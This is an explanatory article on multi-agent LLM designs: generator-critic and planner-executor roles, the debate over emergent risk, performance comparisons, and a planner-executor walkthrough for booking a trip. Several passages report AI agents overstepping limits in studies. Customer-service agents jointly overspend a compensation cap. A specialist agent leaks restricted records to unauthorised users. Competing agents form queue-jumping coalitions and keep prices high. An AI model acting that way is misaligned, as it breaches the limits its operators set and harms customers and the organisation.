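# Dividing AI work between generator and critic, planner and executor: how the designs work and what risks arise from the interaction

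## The four roles, their origins and the meaning of emergent risk

A multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents share one task, each with its own instructions. In the systems companies now build, each agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which can follow written instructions and write code. Commonly, one agent drafts and another criticises the draft, or one agent plans and others carry out the plan. Builders hope that a second agent will catch mistakes, or that splitting up a job too long for one agent will make it manageable. But dividing the work can also create a distinct kind of failure, in which every agent does roughly what its instructions ask and the result is still wrong. People disagree about how often this happens and whether it deserves a special name.

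On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop toward a goal. The harness gives the model its instructions and the state of the job. The model responds, often with a request to use a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a limit on rounds or money. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives students the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that decide their own next step, and calls a fixed sequence of model calls a workflow.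 Many draft-and-criticise loops are closer to workflows by that definition, though the paper adds that errors cascade through workflows too.

### The roles

A role is the part that an agent gets from its instructions, tools and permissions. The generator (also called the actor, writer or builder) produces the work. The critic (or evaluator, judge, reviewer, verifier) judges that work and sends back a score, a verdict or comments. *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025), which covers Google's toolkit for building agents, illustrates the pair with a database query. The generator is told to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, and to fix the errors if it has received feedback. The critic is told to check whether the draft is valid SQL and to answer "PASS" or describe the errors. If the answer is "PASS", the harness ends the loop; otherwise it sends the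 comments back for another draft. Because this critic checks only that the SQL is valid, it can approve a query that fetches the wrong customers.

The planner, which many sources call the orchestrator, breaks a goal into steps and assigns them. The executor (worker, subagent) carries out an assigned step with tools. The message or file that passes work from one agent to another is a handoff. In another of Saboo's examples, an agent writing a report on AI trends hands all the research to a research assistant, which directs a web-search agent and a summarising agent. The first agent waits for the result before continuing. The research assistant is an executor to the agent above it and a planner to the two below, so the labels describe an agent's place in a particular handoff. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the planner's output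 more exactly, as a graph of subtasks that records which steps must wait for which others. The executors generally do not see that graph. As Reid and colleagues point out, each gets only its own piece and so has little chance of noticing that the planner divided the work badly.

These definitions don't require two different models. Huang and Zhou list three forms of the generator and critic: a single model under two sets of instructions, a separate model as critic, and a critic that relies on a tool such as a test suite or a calculator. A critic that runs on the generator's own model may have the same gaps, and then its approval adds less than a builder might suppose. Debates among agents give a hint of this. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that when debates failed, teams of identical models showed fewer failures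 of communication than mixed teams but more failures to recover from a mistake, which they suspect is due to shared blind spots. A tool avoids that problem because the result of running code doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

### Origins

The word "critic" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Anderson used two learning elements to balance a pole on a moving cart. One chose which way to push the cart. The other, the "adaptive critic", learned to predict how well things were going, and changes in its prediction gave the first element feedback at each step. Researchers later called this family of methods actor-critic learning. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, improve two networks by training them against each other. A generator makes fake images, and a discriminator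 learns to tell them from real ones.

Today's language-model loops use the same terms but mostly omit the training. The models don't change while the loop runs, and the critic's comments affect only the text that the generator reads next. A discriminator that lets through a certain kind of fake learns to catch it during training, but a language-model critic with a similar weakness keeps it however many rounds the loop runs.

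The planner and executor roles come from robotics. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey used one program, STRIPS, to work out a sequence of actions and another, PLANEX, to carry it out. During execution, PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan still fitted the state of the world and triggered replanning when it did not.

The language-model versions appeared within about a year. ReAct (2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with tool use. In 2023, Self-Refine had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, Reflexion had an agent keep notes on failed attempts to use on its next try, and Plan-and-Solve asked a model to write a plan before working through it. All four can run on a single model. HuggingGPT, also from 2023, used ChatGPT as a planner and specialised models as executors. MetaGPT gave its agents the job titles of a software company, and Microsoft's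 AutoGen provided a general framework for agents that converse.

Some systems combine the two pairs. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and two universities, repairs faulty office workflows with three agents in sequence. An auditor agent acts as planner. It reads the record of a failed run, finds where it went wrong, and specifies what a repair must achieve. A repair agent then changes the workflow's code, which makes it both executor and generator. A reviewer agent, the critic, compares the old and new code and either approves the change or returns it with reasons. The reviewer approved five repairs after one to four rounds each. The harness then reruns the repaired workflow, because approval does not show that its behaviour has changed. Anthropic's three-agent harness for software development also has a planner, a generator and a critic.

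### What counts as an emergent risk

An emergent risk is a harmful behaviour of the whole system that tests of each agent alone would not have predicted. In practice, a failure is emergent if each agent passes on its own, with its own instructions and realistic inputs, but the agents fail when they work together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly, as collective failure that cannot be predicted from a single agent in isolation. Reid and colleagues distinguish two effects of interaction. It can change how often a familiar failure occurs, as when one agent's false statement spreads because others build on it, or it can produce a failure that a single agent could not have, such as two agents each waiting for the other.

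Ma and colleagues give a clear example from a simulation. Five customer-service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each may pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company also caps the total. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments exceeded the cap, although each payment could stay within the paying agent's limit. The customer was still served, so these runs would have counted as successes in a tally of completed tasks.

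To call something an interaction failure, Ma and colleagues require four things:

- a place where roles meet, such as a handoff, a delegation or a review;
- a contribution from that meeting point to the violation;
- a real breach of a rule that the organisation cares about;
- recorded steps that link the meeting point to the breach.

This definition is more demanding than most uses of the word "emergent" because it requires a mechanism and evidence. It is also looser than the alone-and-together test in one respect, because the meeting point counts as contributing if it creates the violation, amplifies it, or merely lets it through in a way that matters. Suppose a generator writes a bad query and the critic passes it. That can be an interaction failure under Ma and colleagues' definition. Under the alone-and-together test, it is just a bad critic if the critic would have passed the same query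 when tested on its own.

Experiments that change only the interaction test emergent risk more directly. In one by Huang and colleagues, three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. Agent A did this for C in four of six trials and never for B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to finish while B could not afford to. When it carried an $80 fee, the coalition was short-lived and such failures became rarer. The agents and their aims stayed the same, so the rule is the natural explanation, although six trials are limited evidence.

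Their pricing experiment is weaker evidence. Three sellers, each free to undercut the others, kept prices high or rising in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions also gave them a patient, reward-seeking character. These conditions differed in the wording of each seller's own instructions, which is a property of the agent. Neither experiment involves a planner or a critic. Rivals for a scarce resource also have reasons to work against each other that colleagues on one task may lack.

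### Emergent, or badly tested?

The dispute over the word "emergent" is older than language models. In the 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul applied it to software whose behaviour is hard to predict from its components. Rushby, a specialist in proving software correct, suspects in the slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* that the word is "more glitter than substance". Rushby argues that traffic jams look emergent until somebody adds the rule that fast cars cannot overtake slow ones in heavy traffic, after which the jams follow plainly from how drivers behave. On this view, "emergent" describes the state of our knowledge, and failures come from not knowing what we will want from the whole system, how each component behaves, or how the components affect one another.

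Rushby does not deny that correct parts can fail together, and in fact shows how. Suppose engineers have proved that components A and B together deliver some property P, and that A and C deliver Q:

A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q

It does not follow that all three deliver P, because C may disturb the exchange between A and B even while meeting every requirement written for it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that even perfectly aligned models can fail as a group. This reasoning leaves little doubt that such failures are possible, but the hypothesis includes no estimate of how often they occur.

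Some of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. In research on language models, "emergent" often means a sudden jump in ability as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) contrasts that usage with the one in complexity science. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains the stricter requirement that the system reorganise so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict it, as temperature is for a gas. Outward behaviour alone, such as an overspent compensation budget, does not prove that this has happened, and the alone-and-together test does not require such proof.

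The more serious objection is that most of these failures are ordinary errors by one component, which better tests of that component would have caught. The compensation case supports this objection. The agents could look up the customer's payment history, but under stronger pressure to perform they did so less often and paid more. The builder could have found this carelessness by testing a single agent with a ledger that already held other agents' payments. Ma and colleagues report a similar failure in a workflow where one agent asks a specialist agent for restricted records on a user's behalf. The specialist had a channel for asking what the user was allowed to see. It did not ask this in any of the 90 runs, and in 70 of them restricted information reached an unauthorised user.

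One way to tell the two explanations apart is to replay the failure, giving each agent alone the exact inputs it had in the failed run and judging its output by its own instructions. If an output is wrong, the component is at fault and its earlier tests were too easy. If every output is right and the harm still follows, the fault is in the arrangement. Where the instructions are too vague to settle it, a builder can put a better model into the same arrangement, or keep the models and change only who sees what and who must approve. In the compensation case, both the model and the arrangement seem to matter. The cap broke in two of six runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in all six with Mistral Large 3. After a repair to the workflow's controls, with the model unchanged, it held in all 20 runs. That retest used one model, so its result can't be compared directly with the 47 in 60. If the payment history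 had been hidden from the agents, no choice of model would have fixed the failure dependably, and the case for calling it emergent would be much stronger.

Larger collections of failures do not settle the matter, partly because of how researchers sort them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to the agent responsible, attributes about half of them to agents that do concrete work, such as browsing the web or editing code. That favours the component view, but a benchmark designed to identify the responsible agent will tend to attribute failures to individual agents. Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. According to one breakdown of their results, in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42 per cent of failures came from specification and system design and about 37 per cent from misalignment between agents. A vague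 role or a missing stopping rule is the designer's mistake and does not clearly support either view. Even "misalignment between agents" includes incomplete handoffs, some of which must be due to one agent's poor summary.

Pitre and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they also examined successful debates. Of 500 successful debates, 91 per cent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 37 per cent of the successes and 94 per cent of the failures. If individual mistakes are that common in both groups, the exchange between agents plays a large part in determining which ones survive. Some of the gap in recovery is expected, though, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The evidence also comes only from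 debates among open-weight models. Some of the teams had a hierarchy or explicit roles. Hierarchy made the answers switch back and forth less, but neither arrangement detectably lowered the overall failure rate. The study also gives some support to the component explanation, since letting agents retrieve source documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

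## Deciding whether to divide a task among agents

A system with only one agent cannot have an interaction failure, so a builder needs a good reason to add a second. The usual reasons are that several agents can keep their contexts separate, work at the same time, or check each other.

An agent's context is the text its model reads before each response: instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. Every model has a limit on context length, and models tend to reason less well as the context grows, even before it reaches the limit. A subagent that reads forty web pages and returns one paragraph keeps the rest out of the main agent's context. Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, gives this as the benefit of subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which at that time mostly used them to answer well-defined questions. Running agents in parallel mainly saves time.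 Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a planner that sends out three to five executors at once to search the web. Each executor also runs several tools in parallel, and together these changes cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent.

The best-known figures on second opinions come from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a reviewer that sees Devin's changes to the code but none of the conversation that led to them. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan attributes this to the coder having hours of accumulated text in its context while the reviewer starts fresh. These are the company's own figures, and Yan gives no rate of false alarms and no comparison with Devin rereading its own work at the same cost.

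Dividing a task among agents also costs more money, because providers charge by the token, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat, so the multi-agent system costs nearly four times as much as the single agent. Division can also slow the work down. Anthropic's planner waited for a whole batch of executors to finish, so one slow search could delay the entire system.

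Dividing a task also loses information at each handoff. Yan's example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Showing both subagents the full request would help, but the bird and the background might still clash in style, because each subagent makes dozens of small choices that the other never sees.

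### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has *m* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *a*, the whole task succeeds with probability *a*^*m*. At 98 per cent per step, a ten-step task succeeds 81.7 per cent of the time and a hundred-step task only 13 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the figures are 90.4 per cent and 36.6 per cent, as Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Six Sigma Agent*.

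Now add a check after every step that catches half of the failures, and let the harness retry each caught failure once. A step can succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, get caught and succeed on the retry:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.9898

Ten such steps succeed together 90.3 per cent of the time. A fairly poor check has removed almost half of the failed tasks.

This calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. That's reasonable if the first attempt failed by chance, but not if the instruction was ambiguous, because the agent will probably misread it again. If only half of the retries succeed, the figure for ten steps drops to 86 per cent. If none do, it falls back to 81.7 per cent, although the builder still gets a warning. Patel and colleagues justify treating the attempts as independent by running the model with different random seeds and sampling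 settings, but this doesn't make an ambiguous instruction any clearer.

Errors can also cluster in a few tasks, in which case the simple formula underestimates accuracy on whole tasks. For example, an agent that misunderstands 2 per cent of tasks from the start and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest, is 98 per cent accurate both per step and on whole tasks. However, a builder who measures each step separately, with a short context, may overestimate accuracy at step ten of a real run.

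The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects good work. If it wrongly rejects one correct step in ten and the harness simply makes a fresh attempt, the damage is small, and ten steps still succeed 88.5 per cent of the time. But in most draft-and-criticise loops, the generator reads the critic's complaint and tries to fix a fault that isn't there. If half of the wrongly rejected steps end up broken, ten steps succeed only 54 per cent of the time, far worse than with no critic. With the same share broken, a false-alarm rate of just 2 per cent cancels the benefit of the check.

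Dividing a task among agents makes a step more accurate only if the step is easier for an agent that sees it alone, and every handoff can also fail. If three handoffs each succeed 98 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the original ten steps falls from 81.7 to 76.9 per cent. The arithmetic supports adding checks, but it doesn't by itself support dividing the work, because a single agent can check its own code by running a test suite.

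### One agent against several at equal cost

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer Y, the text available to one agent C, and the messages that a team makes from that text M. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

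where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has C could write the messages itself and answer from them, so an ideal single agent cannot do worse than the team. Real models are not ideal readers, though. The inequality also covers only messages made from C, and an executor that searches the web brings in facts that were never there.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several linked facts, which the agents answered without tools. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 41.8 per cent right, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The best team, which used debate, got 38.8 per cent, and a planner with executors working in sequence got 37.9 per cent.

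With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6 per cent. The three teams in which each agent worked on the whole question scored almost as high, at 42.0 to 42.3 per cent, while the two that split the question among executors still scored lower, at 38.7 and 39.9 per cent. Most teams outscored the single agent only at a cap of 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning in any design.

If anything, the comparison favoured the teams. A model doesn't have to use everything a cap allows, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning alone as in the planner's chain. The count also excludes prompts, which a team has to send to every agent. Still, the chain was sometimes better. Of 1,175 questions tested with that model, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the chain. The chain tended to do better by considering more possibilities and worse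 by drifting from the question.

Tran and Kiela also corrupted the context to see when a single agent would lose its advantage. The single agent still did better than the planner's chain when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but it did worse at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the chain ahead. Few builders work with text as corrupted as in the 70 per cent test, so this is weak evidence for dividing a task just because its context is noisy.

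Tasks that use tools are closer to what most builders have in mind. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, a planner directs executors. In the second, the executors also message each other directly. In the third, agents debate as equals, and in the fourth, they work separately and software combines their results. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

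| Benchmark | One agent | Planner and executors | All four team designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% to +6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% to −39% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | −19% to +2% |

Across all six, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent on average, but the results varied enormously. The records of individual runs help to explain why. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched one source after another and covered too little. The team gave news and regulation, company filings, and operations to separate executors, none of which needed the others' results. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns.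 Two of the team's three agents did unnecessary work, one researching the recipe and the other checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

The budgets in this study are less equal than they first appear. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report that every system averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But the planner's team averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The team's overall success rate was almost the same as the single agent's, but its reported success per thousand tokens was less than a third as high, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses look worse, and part of the gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

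Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of a task set. The table fits this rule reasonably well, since the three benchmarks above the threshold show small gains at best. But of the three below it, only financial analysis shows a large gain, so a low score is a poor reason by itself to build a team. The threshold is also less certain than such a precise figure implies. The regression term that produces it was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks, and two of those, on software repair and command-line work, used just 20 tasks each.

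The evidence conflicts on whether to divide tasks that involve many tools. Anthropic lists work with many complex tools among the good uses of a team of agents, while Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead hurts such work most. The results from their own office benchmark, which has 16 tools, don't clearly support either claim.

### Why the budget has to match

In an often-quoted result from Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as planner and Claude Sonnet 4 as executors outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. Asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

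Anthropic does not report giving the single agent and the multi-agent system the same token budget in this test, and its other findings suggest that token use accounts for much of the 90.2 per cent gain. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic itself says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A builder might therefore do just as well without dividing the task, by letting one agent search for longer or by running it four times and choosing the best answer.

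However, a single agent can't always use a larger budget well. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, the single agent gained less than one percentage point when its cap rose from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. An agent that searches for hours also fills up its context. Once a single agent has stopped improving, a team may be the only way to improve accuracy further, although in that experiment the teams only matched the single agent. It makes sense to run both systems at several budgets and compare them at a price the builder would pay.

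When comparing team sizes, total token use matters more than use per agent, because the builder pays for the total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on web-development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total consumption kept rising as the team grew.

### Whether better models remove the need

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is one of the more impressive recent examples of dividing a task among agents. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that agrees on goals with a mathematician and gives each goal to a coordinator. The coordinators hand literature searches, proofs and programming to executors. A coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. The agents run on standard Gemini models with no special training.

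Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the organisers wanted problems that a professional mathematician might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, including three that no system had solved before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19 per cent.

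That gap could also reflect differences in tools, time and token limits. Epoch AI normally tests models in its own harness, with a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. Zheng and colleagues describe two successes on a separate internal set of problems. In one, the system developed code to turn a tiling problem into a logic puzzle for a solver. In the other, reviewers caught errors like those the single models had made. Only the second suggests that adding another agent helps, since a single agent could also have used the solver. Separating the effect of the team from that of the tools and time would require testing Gemini 3.1 Pro alone with the same tools and time.

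The advantage may also be short-lived, because scores on FrontierMath have risen quickly before. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that when the three easier levels came out, models were expected to stay below 5 per cent for years, but within months they were scoring between 10 and 25 per cent. A builder who spends months on a team of agents for Tier 4 therefore has good reason to also test each new model on its own.

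Some results suggest that better models make division less necessary. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, and it later removed parts of its three-agent harness for software development. Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini models without a token cap. Stronger models generally improved both the single agent and the planner's chain, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

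However, better models also work together more effectively. In 2025 Yan argued that agents could not share context well enough to collaborate reliably. Ten months later Yan reported that models had become much better at using tools and summarising their work for others, and that Cognition was running several kinds of agent team in production. In the most effective teams, only one agent writes the code and the others advise it. Cognition also let a cheap model consult an expensive one when it got stuck, which worked poorly at first because the cheap model was bad at recognising when to do so. Pairing two strong models gave better results.

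People also give better models longer tasks. If a new model raises accuracy per step from 98 to 99.8 per cent, it completes a hundred-step task about as often as the old model completed a ten-step one, or about 82 per cent of the time. A builder who moves on to hundred-step tasks therefore needs a check again. Some reasons for dividing a task have little to do with skill. For example, a better model doesn't make it safe to show one agent both confidential records and messages from strangers.

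I​n most cases it is sensible to build the single agent first and add others only when they beat it at the same price. Division is more likely to be worth it when:

- the parts can proceed without each other's results, as in searching many companies' records;
- the material won't fit in one context, and a short summary of each part is enough for the final answer;
- speed matters, and the result is worth several times the tokens;
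- a reviewer with a fresh context catches real errors and raises few false alarms;
- one part of the job needs access that the rest should not have.

It is less likely to be worth it when:

- each step depends closely on the one before;
- several agents would have to edit the same code or document;
- one agent already succeeds about half the time or more;
- executors would need most of the planner's context to do their part properly;
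- a better model, a longer run or an ordinary software test gives the same improvement.

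## Building a planner and an executor

Booking a weekend in Paris is a good worked example because two bookings share one budget and a late train can ruin the plan, though a single agent could probably handle it without a team. Suppose a traveller in London writes: "Book me a trip to Paris from Friday 20 to Sunday 22 November. I need to be there by six on Friday and can't spend more than £500."

The planner turns this request into a plan. Each time an executor reports back, the planner continues, revises the plan or stops.

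### Reading the goal and its constraints

The planner first has to turn the request into conditions that somebody can check. *SafeMind* (2025), a safety benchmark for agents that act in the physical world, distinguishes constraints on the state of the world, on the order of actions and on their timing. The Paris trip has all three:

- The money committed must never exceed £500. If *c*(*t*) is the total after step *t*, then *c*(*t*) ≤ 500 for every *t*.
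- The traveller must approve the bookings before any payment.
- The traveller must reach Paris by 18:00 local time on Friday.

The traveller didn't ask for the approval rule. The builder added it because the cheapest train tickets are often non-refundable.

SafeMind uses a language model to judge whether an agent has respected its constraints, because free-form instructions are hard to translate into fixed rules. For the Paris trip, the harness can do most of the checking with a sum and a timetable, but those checks won't help if the planner misreads the request. If it takes 18:00 to mean London time, it could choose a train that leaves London at 15:30 and arrives two hours and twenty minutes later, at 18:50 in Paris. "There" could also mean the station or the hotel. The planner should ask, or state its assumption where the traveller will see it, because an executor that receives only "arrive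 by 18:00" can't notice the mistake.

### Writing the steps

A reasonable plan for the trip looks like this:

| Step | Task | Needs | Who does it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find return trains that reach Paris by 18:00 on Friday | – | Train executor | Times, prices, refund terms |
| 2 | Find hotels for two nights | – | Hotel executor | Full prices, cancellation terms |
| 3 | Choose a train and a hotel that cost £500 or less together | 1, 2 | Planner | One pair and its total |
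| 4 | Ask the traveller to approve the pair | 3 | Harness | Yes or no |
| 5 | Book the hotel at a cancellable rate | 4 | Hotel executor | Confirmation, amount charged |
| 6 | Buy the train tickets | 5 | Train executor | Confirmation, amount charged |

The hotel comes before the train because the traveller can cancel it if the train purchase fails.

Steps 1 and 2 don't need each other's results, so the plan is a graph of dependencies rather than a simple list. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, an early system built around such graphs. To find how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, its planner writes two searches and a calculation with placeholders for the two market values. Ordinary software runs both searches at once, fills in the placeholders and runs the calculation. ReAct, by contrast,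 calls the model again after every tool result. In the paper's tests, LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct and up to 6.7 times cheaper.

Running the steps in sequence is slower, but each step can use the result of the one before. If the train search first finds a £190 fare, the hotel search can ignore anything above £310. If the two searches run at the same time, the hotel executor may return five hotels that all leave too little money for the train.

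The planner also has to decide how much detail to include. The planner in Plan-and-Act, a system for carrying out tasks on websites (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), writes fairly coarse steps. Its plan for the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project" has just two: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor works out what to click. A coarse step still makes sense if the website changes its layout, whereas "click the third button" may not. But software can check a detailed step more easily. For the Paris trip, it makes sense to keep the searches coarse and make the purchases exact, down to the train number and price, because a mistake there costs money.

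### Handoffs and the record

The handoff for step 1 might read:

> Find return train tickets from London to Paris for one adult, leaving on Friday 20 November and returning on Sunday 22 November. The outward train must arrive by 18:00 Paris time. Tickets and hotel together must cost no more than £500, and another agent is looking for the hotel. Do not buy anything. Return up to five options with times, total price and refund terms. If no train arrives in time, report the earliest arrival instead.

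A shorter handoff would use fewer tokens and give the executor less to misread, but the executor can't follow a constraint that the handoff leaves out. Without the handoff's last sentence, an executor that finds no suitable train may return an unsuitable one.

The shared budget is harder to hand over. The planner could give each executor its own limit to check, say £200 for the train and £300 for the hotel, but the system would then reject a £230 train with a £240 hotel, even though the £470 total is within budget. If the planner instead gives both executors the full £500 and lets them buy, they could spend nearly £1,000 between them. The customer-service agents who overspent their joint compensation budget had much the same problem. In the plan above, the executors can search but not buy until step 4, and the harness checks the total before each payment.

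Each executor should also have only the tools it needs. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy tended to fall as they offered their planner more tools. They examined 20 questions that the system answered correctly with two tools and wrongly with seven. In 17, it had misused a tool, for example by looking up a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. The train executor doesn't need a hotel search, and in step 1 it doesn't need a payment tool either.

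The system also needs a record of what has happened. In Plan-and-Act, the plan serves as that record. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner writes the top contributor's name into the remaining steps, and the executor can discard the old page. This needs no separate memory, but the model can drop or alter a number each time it rewrites the plan. A ledger in the harness keeps prices and confirmation numbers exactly, but only in the fields the builder included. For the Paris trip, the ledger could sensibly hold the amounts, times and approvals, while the planner keeps notes on everything else.

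The planner and the executor may still disagree about the current state. For example, the planner may treat the hotel booking as complete while the executor is looking at a page that still asks for card details. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has both agents report how they interpret the current screen. Before the action runs, the harness sends any conflicting items to both agents and asks them to look at the screen again, without presuming that either reading is right. This requires extra model calls but gives both agents a chance to correct a misreading.

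### Fixed plans and revised plans

ReWOO is an early example of a plan fixed in advance. Its planner writes every step before any tool runs, using placeholders for the results. Workers then call the tools, and a final model, the solver, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. The main attraction in 2023 was cost. Suppose the question, instructions and examples take *F* tokens, each of *k* steps adds *s* tokens, and every call to the model repeats what came before. ReAct then reads about

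*kF* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens. ReWOO's planner and solver each read the fixed text once, and the solver also reads the steps and their results:

2*F* + *ks*

If *F* is 1,000 and *s* is 200, a six-step task takes 9,000 tokens with ReAct and 3,200 with ReWOO. For twenty steps, the figures are 58,000 and 6,000. On six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 64 per cent fewer tokens on average and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. Many providers now charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the financial saving would be smaller today.

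A fixed plan can also stop an agent from getting stuck in a loop. Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found" on a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8 per cent to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4 per cent to 13.2. ReAct often alternated between failing tools until it ran out of space. ReWOO completed its plan and presumably answered some questions from the model's memory. Answering from memory is useful in a quiz, but a booking system should stop if its price search fails, because a remembered price is unreliable.

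A fixed plan relies on guesses about what the tools will return, and those guesses can be wrong. One ReWOO plan included steps to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the page, but the page didn't give it. Fixed plans are even less suited to unknown surroundings. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent may have to find a vase in a room with dozens of drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that can't look first has to plan to search all of them.

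The Paris plan can fail in a similar way. Suppose the traveller approves a £270 hotel and a £190 train, £460 in total. The hotel booking succeeds, but by step 6 the train costs £240, which would bring the total to £510. With a fixed plan, the harness blocks the purchase and the traveller has a hotel but no train. If the planner can revise the plan, it might find an earlier train for £205, or cancel the hotel and look for a cheaper one. A builder can also write simple alternatives into the original plan, such as "if the fare has risen, try the next train on the list". Kim, Moon and colleagues point out that returning to the planner may be better when there are too many branches to write out.

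Erdogan and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, a new plan after every action. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.6 to 53.9 per cent. They had also trained the planner on examples of replanning, so part of the gain may come from the training. Replanning also reduces the separation between the roles, because a planner that looks at the page before every action does much of what a single agent would do. Because replanning after every action is slow, Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when to request a new plan. But the executor won't request one for a problem it hasn't detected. For the Paris trip, the harness can request a new plan whenever a step fails, a price changes or an arrival time moves past 18:00.

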